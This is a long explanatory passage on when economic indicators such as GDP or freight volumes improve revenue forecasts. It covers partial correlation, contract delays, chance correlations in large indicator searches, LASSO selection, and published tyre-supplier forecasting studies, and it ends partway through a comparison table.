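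In the published version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, the 5% test keeps a variable whose true coefficient is two standard errors from zero 51% of the time, and the 16% test keeps it 72% of the time. With 24 quarters, such a variable has a partial correlation of about 0.38 and would reduce the team's error by about 5.5%, so the 5% test would discard a useful indicator about half the time. With 50 observations, leaving out the useful variable raises the mean squared error by 6%, while including a worthless one raises it by only about 2%.

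The looser test also lets in more worthless variables, as Castle and colleagues acknowledge. It makes sense when the team has good reason to expect one particular indicator to work, but not when it is searching through hundreds.

### Whether weak correlation explains a null result

Gajewar and Bansal attributed the lack of improvement at Microsoft to weak correlation between revenue and the two indicators. That would be a sufficient explanation if the partial correlation was weak and the effect was linear and immediate. At a partial correlation of 0.1, for example, an indicator could reduce the error by at most 0.5%, and estimating its coefficient from a few years of data would add more error than that. But they refer only to a correlation with quarterly revenue, and an indicator can have a useful partial correlation even when its ordinary correlation is weak.

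Suppose trend and seasonality explain 81% of the variance in a segment's revenue and are uncorrelated with the indicator. An ordinary correlation of 0.2 between the indicator and revenue is then a partial correlation of 0.46, because partial correlation is based only on the remaining 19% of the variance. The largest possible gain in accuracy is therefore 11%, rather than the 2% you would calculate from the ordinary correlation.

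A delay can also hide an effect. Suppose machinery orders affect equipment revenue two quarters later, with a partial correlation of 0.6. If growth in orders has a correlation of 0.5 from one quarter to the next, fading to 0.25 over two quarters, orders and revenue in the same quarter will have a correlation of only about 0.15. The team would conclude that adding same-quarter orders could reduce its forecast error by at most 1%, when orders from two quarters earlier could reduce it by up to 20%. Microsoft's multi-year contracts make such a delay quite plausible.

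Even an indicator with a linear, immediate effect improves forecasts much more in some quarters than in others. When the indicator is at its average, knowing its value does not improve the forecast. When it is three standard deviations from its average, an indicator with a partial correlation of 0.3 would reduce the team's expected error from 6.6% to 5.6%, about three times the average proportional gain even before allowing for estimation error. The published paper by Castle and colleagues includes a more extreme case, in which a variable jumps by four standard deviations just after the sample ends. Leaving out a moderately useful variable then nearly doubled the mean squared error, while including a worthless one raised it by about 40%. Both figures assume that the forecaster knew the variable's new value. If the forecaster used its past average instead, the models with and without the variable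 did equally badly.

The relation may also exist only in recessions. Suppose two of the team's 24 quarters fell in a recession. In the other 22, the univariate forecast had a root mean squared error of 4%, and the indicator was unrelated to the misses. In the two recession quarters, the indicator was two standard deviations below its normal level and revenue came in 11% below the forecast. The overall error is still 5%, and the correlation between the indicator and the misses is 0.31, which is not significant at the 5% level. With that correlation, using the indicator could reduce the error by at most a twentieth.

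In a similar quarter, a linear model fitted to these data would lower the forecast by only about 3.4% of revenue, because its single coefficient also has to fit the 22 ordinary quarters. A rule that lowered the forecast by 11% in recessions and left it unchanged otherwise would have reduced the overall error from 5.0% to 3.8%. But the team would have to estimate that 11% from only two quarters, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. If the data included no recession, the team could not estimate the effect at all.

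Two variables can be related and still have no correlation. If customers postpone orders whenever interest rates move sharply in either direction, orders drop whether rates rise or fall, and the correlation between interest-rate changes and orders can be exactly zero.

Microsoft's random forest could in principle have picked up effects like these, because it does not need a straight-line relation, but it apparently had no training quarters from the financial crisis. The correlation that Gajewar and Bansal describe covers the crisis, but only as a few of 28 quarters. Partial correlations at several delays, with the crisis quarters shown separately, would have tested their explanation much better.

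## Judging whether a business's revenue follows the economy

Revenue is most likely to follow the economy when it comes from many small orders that customers can postpone. The link is weakest when a few customers provide most of the revenue, or when customers have signed multi-year contracts. The team can usually tell which description fits a segment before downloading any data, and can then judge whether an indicator has a realistic chance of exceeding the break-even correlation of about 0.2.

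### How much of a firm's sales growth is its own

The most detailed evidence on revenue comes from *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Méjean, 2014), which uses tax and customs records of about 1.58 million French firms from 1990 to 2007. The paper splits each firm's annual sales growth in each country into a common part, which is the average growth of all French firms in the same sector selling to that country, and a firm-specific part, which is the remainder. If French carmakers' sales in Germany grew by 3% on average and one carmaker's grew by 10%, its firm-specific growth was 7 percentage points.

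The firm-specific part accounted for 98.7% of the variance in growth rates. The other 1.3% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11 between a firm's growth and the average for its sector and market. GDP would usually have an even weaker correlation with a firm's growth, because it misses changes that affect only one sector. Di Giovanni and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a firm-specific share above 90% for American firms.

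Economic indicators are more likely to help large businesses than these figures suggest, because most firms are small and small firms' sales are more volatile. The standard deviation of annual sales growth was 23% for the average combination of firm and market, but 13% for the 100 largest. If the common part of growth is the same size for both groups, the correlation for the largest rises to about 0.20, which is roughly the break-even level with 24 observations.

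The method also counts some of the economy's effect as firm-specific, because it assumes every firm in a sector responds equally to a common change. If a recession cuts a sector's sales by 10% and a luxury brand's by 20%, the method counts half of the brand's fall as firm-specific, although the recession caused all of it. When di Giovanni and colleagues let the response vary with a firm's size, age and other characteristics, they still found that firm-specific changes contributed heavily to swings in total French sales.

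Firm-specific changes can spread from one business to another. A strike at a carmaker, for example, reduces its suppliers' sales. In the French data, firm-specific changes moving together contributed about three times as much to swings in total sales as the direct effect of individual firms. The authors attribute this at least partly to links between suppliers and customers. A business with a few large customers will therefore probably learn more from those customers' production plans than from GDP.

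*Some Preliminary Findings on the Association between the Earnings of a Firm* (Brown and Ball, 1967) compared firms' earnings with those of their industry and the economy. A 1974 article, *Industry-Wide Commonalities in Earnings*, suggests that industry-wide events, such as a change in consumers' tastes, explain changes in earnings at least as well as economy-wide events do. This is a reason to try a measure of the customers' industry before GDP. The link to the wider economy may also have grown stronger. According to *Did Earnings Lose Their Relevance*, firms' earnings have become less correlated with their own past and more correlated with earlier aggregate earnings.

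### Contracts that delay the effect

Long contracts weaken the short-run link between revenue and the economy, even when customers are sensitive to the economy. Suppose a segment's customers sign three-year contracts, one-twelfth of the contracts expire each quarter, and a recession leads a fifth of customers to leave when their contracts end. With no new customers, revenue will be 1.7% lower after one quarter, 6.7% after four and 20% after twelve. If the team's forecasts are usually off by 5%, it would hardly notice the first quarter's loss.

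Because the decline is gradual, a univariate forecast that tracks the trend will pick up much of it after a few quarters. Adding GDP could still help detect the decline earlier, but this would mainly improve forecasts a year or more ahead.

Not every subscription gives this protection. Customers can cancel a monthly subscription almost at once, and usage-based contracts, which are common in cloud computing, let them spend less without cancelling. The team should look at how quickly a customer can reduce its payments, whatever the contract is called.

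### Weighting growth by where a business sells

A company's home economy may also be the wrong one to watch. *Global Expertise of Financial Analysts* (Ma, Markov and Wu, 2016) reports that 34% of listed US companies had foreign sales in 2014, and that these averaged 40% of those companies' total sales. Large firms are especially exposed to foreign economies. *Foreign Shocks as Granular Fluctuations* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean, 2018) found that the largest French firms were the most likely to have international connections and were the main channel through which foreign shocks reached France.

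One solution is to weight each country's expected growth by its share of sales. Suppose a segment makes 50% of its sales in the United States, 30% in Germany and 20% in China, and forecasters expect growth of 2%, 0.5% and 5%. The weighted figure is

0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.15%

If the forecasts for the following year are 2%, −1.5% and 3%, the weighted figure falls to 1.15%, even though the US forecast has not changed. The weighted figure also needs only one coefficient, instead of one for each country's growth rate.

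Tuna, Richardson and Li (2014) tested this approach in *Macro to micro*, using 198,315 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) from around the world between 1998 and 2010. Combining firms' exposure to each country with forecasts of that country's performance improved forecasts of the firms' results, most clearly for firms that sold only at home. The relation was stronger after periods in which expected growth differed widely between countries. These results are only indirect evidence about revenue, because the study forecast profitability, according to *Macro to Micro* (2014), a summary of the paper by the investment firm AQR.

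Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 9,843 firm-years for US companies with at least a quarter of their sales abroad. They used growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund and controlled for the previous year's earnings, the firm's size and several other characteristics. When weighted growth was one standard deviation higher (about 1.7 percentage points), the next year's earnings were higher by 0.57% of the share price, or about 15% of average earnings. The foreign part of the weighted figure significantly predicted earnings, but the US part did not.

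US growth affects all of these companies, but the regression cannot measure that effect because it includes a separate adjustment for each year, which absorbs anything that affects all firms in that year. It can only compare firms within the same year, such as one selling mainly to China and one selling mainly to Germany. This may also explain why Tuna and colleagues found the clearest gains among purely domestic firms. Their sample covered 45 countries, so domestic firms in different countries faced different growth rates in the same year.

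Ma and colleagues fitted their regressions to the whole sample and did not make out-of-sample forecasts for individual firms. A relationship that is clear across thousands of firm-years may still be too weak to improve forecasts for one company with 24 quarters of data.

Professional analysts appear to make too little use of this information. Ma and colleagues found that actual earnings tended to exceed analysts' forecasts by more when expected foreign growth was higher. Analysts accounted for growth in a company's five largest markets reasonably well but neglected the smaller ones. Managers who adjust forecasts by hand may also neglect smaller markets, and using a weighted figure is an easy way to correct this. A business can calculate its weights more accurately than an outside researcher, who may know only its sales by region.

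The country on an invoice may not be where the final demand comes from, though. A company that sells parts to a German machine builder may depend on factories in China that buy the machines. Its country weights should reflect final demand, as far as the team can trace it.

### Forecasting earnings and forecasting revenue

The largest reported gain is also for earnings. *Automated Earnings Forecasts* (Ball and Ghysels, 2018) forecasts companies' earnings up to a quarter ahead, using regressions that can combine quarterly earnings with monthly and daily data. According to a 2018 summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, the regressions used six macroeconomic variables and two based on each firm's share returns. The regressions' errors were 36% smaller than those of a model using only past earnings and 10% smaller than those of analysts. Combining the regressions' forecasts with the analysts'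 was more accurate than using the analysts' alone.

The 36% reduction in root mean squared error comes from all the variables together, so it doesn't show how much the macroeconomic ones contributed. A single indicator would need a partial correlation of about 0.77 to achieve the same reduction, so the economy alone is unlikely to explain it. The model includes share returns, which reflect news about the individual company, such as a new product or a profit warning. At such short horizons, it can also use data published after the quarter has begun, while the simpler model has only earlier quarters' earnings. A segment of a larger company has no share price of its own, so someone forecasting its revenue would lack one of the model's most specific inputs.

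Earnings also respond to the economy in ways that revenue does not. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, fixed costs of $60 million and other costs equal to 30% of revenue, which leaves a profit of $10 million. If revenue falls by 5%, profit falls by 35%, to $6.5 million. Fixed costs magnify any fall in revenue this way, including one caused by losing a single customer, so this effect alone does not make earnings easier to predict from GDP. But interest rates, energy prices and exchange rates also change costs directly, so an indicator can help predict a company's earnings without improving a forecast of its revenue.

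### Product sales and segment totals

An economic effect that is invisible in the sales of one product can be clear in the total for a segment. If growth in each product's sales is the sum of a common economic part, with standard deviation c, and an independent part of its own, with standard deviation s, the correlation between growth in the total and the economic part is

r = c / √(c² + s²H)

Here H is the sum of the squared sales shares. It is 1 for a single product and 1/100 for 100 products of equal size. With c at 2% and s at 20%, the results are as follows:

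| Products in the total | Correlation with the economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 25 of equal size | 0.45 |
| 100 of equal size | 0.71 |
| 100, one of which makes up half of sales | 0.20 |

Combining products averages out their separate ups and downs but leaves their shared movement unchanged. The last row shows how one dominant product can undo most of this benefit. Real products also share changes unrelated to the economy, such as a company-wide price rise, so the correlation for a real segment will usually be lower than the formula gives.

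The French data show the same effect across a whole economy. The common part explained 1.3% of the variance in individual firms' growth in each market. For total sales, its standard deviation was 53% of that of overall growth, which corresponds to about 28% of the variance. The firm-specific part remained larger even then, at 80% of the standard deviation, because very large firms don't average out and because firms' changes are linked. (The two percentages add up to more than 100% because variances add up and standard deviations do not.)

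Analysts who forecast one company at a time can miss economic effects that many companies share. Sharpe and Gil de Rubio Cruz (2024), in *Predicting Analysts' S&P 500 Earnings Forecast Errors and Stock Market Returns*, added up analysts' forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500 share index. GDP forecasts and recent movements in the dollar predicted large errors in the total. A small economic effect is easy to overlook in one company's earnings, but it pushes many companies' earnings the same way, so the errors accumulate. *When Micro Firms Speak Macro* (2022) cites a 2002 finding that analysts' forecasts for an index were more accurate than the sum of their forecasts for its members.

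A business still needs forecasts for individual products, for example to decide how much stock to hold. *The impact of macroeconomic leading indicators on inventory management* (2017), a conference abstract, proposes using indicators to forecast the total and past sales to forecast each product, then reconciling the two. Suppose the product forecasts add up to $100 million, but the forecast of the total, which uses an indicator, is $94 million. The simplest reconciliation cuts every product forecast by 6%. Other methods adjust both the total and the product forecasts, giving more weight to those that have been more reliable.

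*Inventory management with leading indicator augmented hierarchical forecasts* (Sagaert and Kourentzes, 2025) addresses the same problem. According to Scientia's profile of Sagaert's research, forecasts with leading indicators are more dependable, meaning that actual needs never stray too far from the forecast, though they are not necessarily more accurate. For setting stock levels, this can matter more than a smaller average error, since a business keeps spare stock to cover large misses.

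Combining the revenue of too many products can also hide the economy's effect. In a recession, a machinery company may sell fewer new machines but do more repairs on old ones. Its total revenue would then change little, although both sales and repairs respond to the economy. It is usually best to test an indicator on the combined revenue of many products whose customers react to the economy in the same way.

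### Different results within one industry

Even within one industry, some series follow the economy more closely than others. Chakraborty, Khan and Ghosal (2026), in *Assessing the informative value of macroeconomic indicators for public health forecasting*, tried to predict three monthly US series: employment in health care and social assistance, applications to start businesses in that sector, and spending on health care construction. They used the previous month's values of six indicators, including retail sales, inventories, total construction spending and the trade balance. In their main test, they fitted several types of model to data up to January 2021 and forecast the following four years.

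The indicators gave a consistent signal for employment and construction, but a weaker or less stable one for other targets. An equipment maker that supplies new hospitals might therefore find a useful indicator more easily than an equipment maker that supplies newly founded clinics. Business applications in the sector rose sharply during the pandemic, and a model trained on earlier data would have had little chance to learn that pattern.

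However, the steady signals are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the models predicted each series from the indicators alone, so their accuracy does not show that adding the indicators would improve a forecast based on the series' own past values. Health care employment and retail sales both rose over most of the period, so part of the signal may just be a shared upward trend. Total construction spending, one of the six indicators, also includes health care construction, so it partly contained the series it was meant to predict.

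### Orders, deferred revenue and customer data

A company's own records often predict next quarter's revenue better than any published economic series. Orders show what customers have already agreed to buy. Deferred revenue is money that customers have paid for goods or services the company has not yet delivered, and much of it becomes revenue on a known schedule.

Suppose confirmed orders cover 80% of next quarter's revenue but only 10% of revenue four quarters ahead. A downturn that reduces uncommitted sales by 10% will then lower revenue by 2% next quarter and by 9% four quarters ahead. An economic indicator can therefore improve the forecast for four quarters ahead much more than the forecast for next quarter.

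A company's orders may also already reflect the economy. Customers who expect a recession order less before the company's revenue falls, so GDP may add nothing to a forecast that includes orders. If the company has reliable order data, the team should test whether the indicator improves a forecast based on both orders and past revenue. Otherwise it might credit GDP with information that the order data already contained.

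Retailers' accounts also contain information useful for forecasting sales. In *Do Inventory and Gross Margin Data Improve Sales Forecasts*, Kesavan, Gaur and Raman forecast US retailers' annual sales together with their inventory and margins. Their forecasts were more accurate than analysts' consensus forecasts. A retailer whose stock is growing much faster than its sales may soon have to cut prices, which past sales alone would not reveal.

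More detailed customer data do not always make forecasts of total revenue more accurate. Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, used weekly card transactions at 966 US companies in 25 industries. They divided sales into the number of new customers, repeat orders per customer and average order value, and trained a neural network to forecast all three together while checking that the components combined into plausible revenue.

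The network's average error for total sales was 30% lower than that of the best established method based on customer data. But it was only 2.65% lower than that of a similar network that forecast total sales from past sales alone, a difference small enough to be chance. So most of the 30% improvement probably came from a better forecasting method.

The customer data are still useful for explaining a forecast. If revenue is falling because fewer new customers are arriving, a company might respond differently than if regular customers were spending less per order. The data could also help the team choose an indicator, because consumers' incomes may affect order size more than the number of new customers.

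Kim and colleagues' data cover January 2016 to February 2020, a period of economic growth, so they cannot show how well customer data would predict a recession. All the models were less accurate for companies whose customer numbers and spending were highly volatile. These companies may have to accept wider margins of error whichever data they use.

### Questions to ask about a segment

The team can ask the following questions about each segment before it searches for indicators:

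| Question | An indicator is more likely to help if | An indicator is less likely to help if |
|---|---|---|
| How much of next year's revenue have customers already committed to? | Little of it | Most of it |
| Can customers postpone the purchase? | Yes, as with new machinery | No, as with spare parts for a machine in daily use |
| How quickly can customers reduce their payments? | Within a quarter | Only when a contract of several years ends |
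| How many customers provide half of revenue? | Hundreds | Two or three |
| What happened to revenue in past recessions? | It fell at about the same time as rivals' | It hardly changed, or changed for reasons of its own |

Signs of whether revenue follows the economy may conflict. A maker of aircraft parts may have customers who are sensitive to the economy but also several years of orders, so an indicator might help forecast revenue for the year after next but not for next quarter. The pandemic recession of 2020 is a poor guide to how a segment would behave in an ordinary downturn, because governments closed some businesses and demand for others soared.

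For a consumer business, the answer to the second question depends on what it sells. Osadchiy, Gaur and Seshadri (2013), in *Sales Forecasting with Financial Indicators and Experts' Input*, base a forecasting method for retailers on the idea that people's spending depends on the returns on their shares. Those returns also affect how people divide their spending between necessities and things they could do without. Share prices are therefore a more promising indicator for a jeweller than for a grocer.

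As a quick check, the team can compare the company's revenue growth with the growth its competitors publish. If growth at several competitors tends to rise and fall with the company's own, they probably share a cause that some published data series might capture. If the growth rates are unrelated, GDP is unlikely to help. The comparison works badly in a market with only two or three sellers, because one company's gain is often another's loss, which can hide a change in total demand.

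The team can also list the largest errors in its univariate forecast and look up what caused each one. If the causes were a lost contract, a late shipment and a rival's price cut, no economic indicator would have prevented the errors. Order records and correspondence are safer sources for the causes than memory, because managers may find it easier to blame the economy than their own decisions.

The team will need to split some segments before it can answer these questions. Suppose $40 million of the industrial equipment segment's $100 million in quarterly revenue comes from maintenance contracts. The team can forecast most of that $40 million from the contracts and look for an indicator only for the $60 million of equipment sales. If a recession cuts equipment sales by 15%, the segment's revenue falls by 9%, nearly twice its usual forecast error.

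## Choosing indicators and lead times

When the economy picks up, more goods travel by road, so truck tyres wear out faster and hauliers replace them sooner. Sagaert and colleagues gave this as a reason why economic indicators might lead the sales of the tyre-industry supplier they studied. In *Improved tactical sales forecasting for global supply chains* (2016), the Lancaster Centre for Forecasting separates the choice of an indicator into which series helps predict sales and how far ahead of sales it moves. Having a reason why an indicator might lead sales helps with both choices.

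In the tyre example, freight volumes are a better choice than GDP because they are more closely tied to the mileage that wears out tyres. If tyres last 100,000 kilometres and the trucks on the road have tyres of every age, a 10% rise in mileage increases replacements by about 10% almost at once, because more tyres reach the end of their life each month. The supplier sells raw material to tyre makers, so much of the delay before its own sales rise probably comes from dealers and tyre makers selling from stock before they order more. *Temporal Big Data for Tire Industry Tactical Sales Forecasting*, a companion paper on the same company by Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues, adds that if the upswing lasts, hauliers buy new trucks, which also need tyres. Freight could therefore lead the supplier's sales by a month or two through replacements and by much longer through new trucks.

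### Chance correlations in a large search

A team with no reason to expect a particular indicator to predict its revenue could compare its revenue with every series in FRED and keep the best match. This search will find high correlations even if none of the series has anything to do with revenue.

The size of these chance correlations is easy to calculate. For two unrelated, normally distributed series with n independent observations, the squared correlation follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) explains. An equivalent method is to convert the correlation r into a t-statistic:

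t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 24 quarters and a correlation of 0.6, t is 0.6 × √22 / 0.8, or 3.52. An unrelated series has a probability of 0.00194 of doing at least this well in either direction. Among 1,000 unrelated series, about two will therefore have a correlation stronger than 0.6, and the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00194)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%

The same calculation gives the typical (median) strength of the best correlation in searches of different sizes:

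| Unrelated series searched | Best correlation, 24 quarters | Best correlation, 60 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

Trying each series at several lead times enlarges the search. A team that tests 1,000 series at leads of one to four quarters has 4,000 candidates, and the best will typically reach 0.69 by chance.

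An indicator chosen this way does more harm than a worthless indicator picked at random, because the search tends to select series with large, misleading coefficients. Suppose the team's univariate forecast has an error of 5%, and the chosen series has a correlation of 0.64 with its past errors purely by chance. Adding the series appears to cut the error to 3.8% on past data, but raises it to about 5.9% in new quarters.

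Searching for combinations of indicators is even more likely to turn up a chance match. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports a simulation with 60 observations and up to 6,400 irrelevant variables. In the largest search, the best combination of four variables was practically indistinguishable from the target.

Slow-moving series also produce stronger chance correlations. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, show that when each value of a series depends partly on the one before, the variance of the chance correlation grows by a factor of about

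(1 + φ₁φ₂) / (1 − φ₁φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the correlations of the two series with their own previous values. If both are 0.8, which is plausible for year-over-year growth rates, the factor is 4.6, so 24 quarters carry about as much information as five independent observations. If either is zero, the factor is 1. This is another reason to look for correlations with the part of revenue growth that its own past does not explain, since that part should have little correlation with its previous value.

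The team can measure how strong a correlation its search would find by chance. It replaces the revenue series with random numbers, reruns the entire search and records the best correlation, then repeats this a few hundred times. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) proposes a similar comparison for models with several selected inputs. In its genetics example, a model with 25 selected inputs has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. That correlation is hard to call impressive unless it exceeds the 90th or 95th percentile of the correlations that the best 25 inputs would achieve with random noise.

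### How LASSO selects indicators

LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) is a regression method that can choose from more inputs than there are observations. Ordinary least squares cannot do this, because with enough inputs it can fit the past perfectly in endlessly many ways. LASSO chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − β₀ − Σₚ βₚxₜₚ)² + λ Σₚ |βₚ|

The first term is the sum of squared errors, as in ordinary regression. The second is a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. An input gets a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the squared errors by more than it increases the penalty. The inputs must first be scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Otherwise, the penalty would depend on whether a series is in dollars or millions of dollars.

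If revenue is on the same scale as the inputs and the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, each coefficient is the input's correlation with revenue, moved towards zero by λ/(2n). If the correlation is smaller than λ/(2n) in size, the coefficient is exactly zero. With 24 quarters and λ = 19.2, the reduction is 0.4, so three inputs with correlations of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would get coefficients of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. In ordinary regression, the coefficients would equal the correlations.

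The shrinkage is useful after a search because the strongest correlations are usually exaggerated. But a chance correlation of 0.64 would still pass this threshold as easily as a real one.

Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the past observations into, say, ten groups, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every group has been predicted. One option is the λ with the smallest average error. Many forecasters, including Sagaert and colleagues, prefer a larger λ whose error is within one standard error of the minimum, which leaves fewer inputs in the model. If the groups are random, the model may be fitted on data from February and April and then used to predict March. This is easier than forecasting, so cross-validation can still let in too many inputs.

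Economic databases contain many near-duplicates, such as the same employment series with and without seasonal adjustment. When two inputs are almost identical, LASSO tends to keep the one that fits slightly better and drop the other. The choice hardly affects the forecast, but a few more months of data can reverse it. A series that LASSO dropped may therefore be just as relevant as the one it kept.

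Similar inputs can also cause LASSO to keep irrelevant ones. In a simulation by Tonini and colleagues, 10 of 20 independent inputs affected the outcome. As the series became slower-moving, LASSO selected more irrelevant inputs but about the same number of relevant ones. To address this, they fit an ARMA model (ARIMA without the differencing step) to each indicator, then give LASSO only the part of the indicator that its own past did not predict, along with past values of the series being forecast. In a test on euro-area inflation, this method produced more accurate forecasts with fewer inputs than the standard LASSO methods they compared it with.

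### A search through 67,851 indicators

The tyre supplier study is a hard test of LASSO. Sagaert and colleagues had four monthly sales series, for passenger-car and truck tyres in the United States and Europe. The first models used 66 months of data, from January 2007 to June 2012, a period that included a steep fall in sales at the end of 2008.

They took every complete monthly series from FRED that was still being updated, 67,851 in all. Each could lead sales by one to 12 months, which made 814,212 possible inputs. If these were all independent of sales and of each other, the strongest correlation with 66 months of sales would typically be about 0.56.

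They fitted a separate model for each horizon, using only indicator values already known on the forecast date. A forecast one month ahead could use all 12 leads. A forecast five months ahead could use only leads of five months or more, which left 542,808 inputs. A forecast 12 months ahead could use only the 67,851 indicators at a lead of 12 months.

The researchers also tried a smaller set of indicators. They interviewed the company's supply chain manager about recent industry reports and asked why each factor should affect sales. The interview produced a list of keywords, and 1,082 indicators in the database were related to them, less than 2% of the total. The company's experts could not narrow these down to a few series, so the researchers used LASSO to make the final selection.

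The company was using Holt-Winters, and the researchers also compared LASSO with ETS. The table gives the MAPE of each method across the four series:

| Months ahead | Company's method | ETS | LASSO, all indicators | LASSO, pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 15.8% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 13.7% | 15.9% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 13.5% |
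| 5 | 16.4% | 15.0% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 17.3% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 7 | 18.5% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| 8 | 19.7% | 13.1% | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| 9 | 21.8% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 25.2% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 19.2% |
| 11 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| 12 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| Average | 18.6% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 15.1% |

Sagaert and colleagues report that LASSO improved accuracy by 18.8% over the company's existing method, Holt-Winters, cutting the forecast error from 18.6% to 15.1%. Switching to ETS, which uses no outside data, would have cut the error to 15.3%. The indicators therefore account for only 0.2 of the 3.5 percentage points by which the error fell, and LASSO on the full database did slightly worse than ETS.

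The best method depended on the horizon, which the average does not show. The company's own method was best one month ahead. From two to six months ahead, LASSO with the pre-selected indicators had an average error of 13.2%, against 15.5% for ETS, a reduction of about 15%, which would require a partial correlation of about 0.53. From ten to 12 months ahead, the same model did worse than ETS, with an average error of 20.8% against 17.5%. At 12 months, simply repeating the figure from a year earlier gave an error of 16.2%.

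The researchers attribute the pattern to a shortage of indicators with long leads, since it is easier to find a series that moves a quarter before sales than one that moves a year before. When they gave LASSO the indicators' actual future values, so that it could use short leads at every horizon, its average error fell to 13.8%.

The supplier could make some use of the gains at two to six months, because it orders raw materials four to six months ahead. Moving production between plants requires forecasts nine to 12 months ahead, where the indicators mostly did not help. A company could use indicators for the shorter horizons and ETS for the rest. Using ETS from ten months onwards would have cut the average error to 14.3%, but that figure is optimistic because the switch point comes from the test results.

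Each figure also rests on little data. According to the companion paper, the test covered seven successive monthly forecasts, so each horizon has 28 errors from four related series over overlapping periods. The unusually low ETS error at seven months came mainly from one series. A difference of 0.2 points in the average could easily disappear with another half-year of data, although the advantage at two to six months is larger and appears at each of those horizons.

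ETS and LASSO also differ in ways other than their use of indicators. The best LASSO model contained seasonal adjustments and indicators but no past sales. Adding past sales made its forecasts slightly more accurate one month and four to six months ahead, but raised the average error to 15.7%. The closest univariate counterpart to that version, an ARIMA model without the moving-average part, had an error of 19.5%. This suggests that the indicators contained information missing from past sales, but that ETS made better use of past sales than either model.

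### Simpler searches and expert pre-selection

Two simpler ways of choosing indicators did badly in the same test, even though both used the manager's list. A regression on the single indicator most correlated with sales had an average error of 20.3%. Stepwise regression, which adds one indicator at a time according to how much it improves the fit, chose from the 20 most correlated series and had an error of 21.1%, and of 33.2% at 12 months. Both methods start from the highest correlations in past data, where chance matches are most likely, and neither shrinks the coefficients. Sagaert and colleagues also blame overlap between the indicators and stepwise regression's limited search of the possible combinations.

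Stepwise selection can work well. In *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, Wang, Zhu and Yu (2025) found that classical forward stepwise selection was about as good as the best method they reviewed and better than other, more sophisticated ones. But forecasters of employment or inflation often have decades of data, so they run less risk of choosing an indicator that matches only by chance than a forecaster with 66 months of sales.

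The manager's pre-selection reduced LASSO's average error by half a point. It improved forecasts two to nine months ahead, but the full database gave better forecasts at 10 and 12 months. A keyword list can exclude useful series along with irrelevant ones, and the manager may have found it easier to think of causes that act within a few months. The manager may also have had the benefit of hindsight if the interview took place after the test period, which began in July 2012.

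Selecting predictors first has also helped in forecasting GDP growth. Anaxagorou and Pashourtidou (2022) found that it gave smaller errors than both a simple univariate forecast and a model using all the predictors. The selected predictors included many business and consumer surveys. Domestic series made up a larger share of those selected for forecasts one quarter ahead, and foreign series a larger share at longer horizons, so indicators that suit a forecast for next quarter may not suit one for next year.

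### The indicators LASSO chose

With the manager's list, LASSO used an average of 15 inputs for forecasts one month ahead and ten for forecasts 12 months ahead. Across all horizons and forecast dates, it used an average of 88 different inputs for each sales series, based on 61 indicators. It chose only between one and seven of these inputs consistently. It added and dropped the rest as the data or the horizon changed, as one would expect of near-duplicates and chance matches.

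The consistently selected indicators included employment at car dealers, consumer prices for solid fuels and national registrations of passenger cars. Car registrations appeared in the models for several sales series, with leads of one to four months. Sagaert and colleagues think this fits what they expected of demand. The link must be indirect, though, because a new car already has tyres when it is registered. Perhaps a rise in registrations means that dealers' stocks are falling and carmakers will soon build more cars.

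The choices from the full database are harder to explain. In the companion paper, Sagaert and colleagues report that only 6.4% of the selected indicators were transport and automotive series, while 18.5% were labour series, 12.4% consumer prices, 9.6% government services and 5.0% food manufacturing. Some of these may reflect general economic conditions, and categories with more series have more chances to be selected. But food manufacturing has no obvious connection with tyres, and a manager would struggle to judge whether such a relation will continue.

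Plausible indicators do not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In a later study of a tyre manufacturer, described below, LASSO often selected wholesale vehicle sales, fuel prices and employment in specialised freight trucking. All three make sense for such a company, but the forecasts were less accurate than those from ETS.

### Later studies of sales forecasting

That study is by Sagaert, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating macroeconomic leading indicators in tactical capacity planning*. Verstraete, Aghezzaf and Desmet (2020), in *A leading macroeconomic indicators' based framework to automatically generate tactical sales forecasts*, tested a related method on three companies' data. Gerritsen and Reshadat (2022), in *Identifying Leading Indicators for Tactical Truck Parts' Sales Predictions Using LASSO*, studied a supplier of replacement truck parts in Europe. McGorty and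 Yang (2025), in *Use of Forward Indicators to Support Demand Planning for Tempur-Sealy International*, worked with an American mattress company. Their results range from a large gain to a clear loss:

| Sales forecast | Choice of indicators | Benchmark | Error compared with benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres, five plants, up to 6 months ahead | LASSO, from 1,011 series | ETS | 15% larger |
| Three companies in different regions | LASSO, for the long-term trend only | Best conventional method | 25.6% smaller |
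| Truck parts | LASSO, from 34 series | Other models tested | 2.38% smaller |
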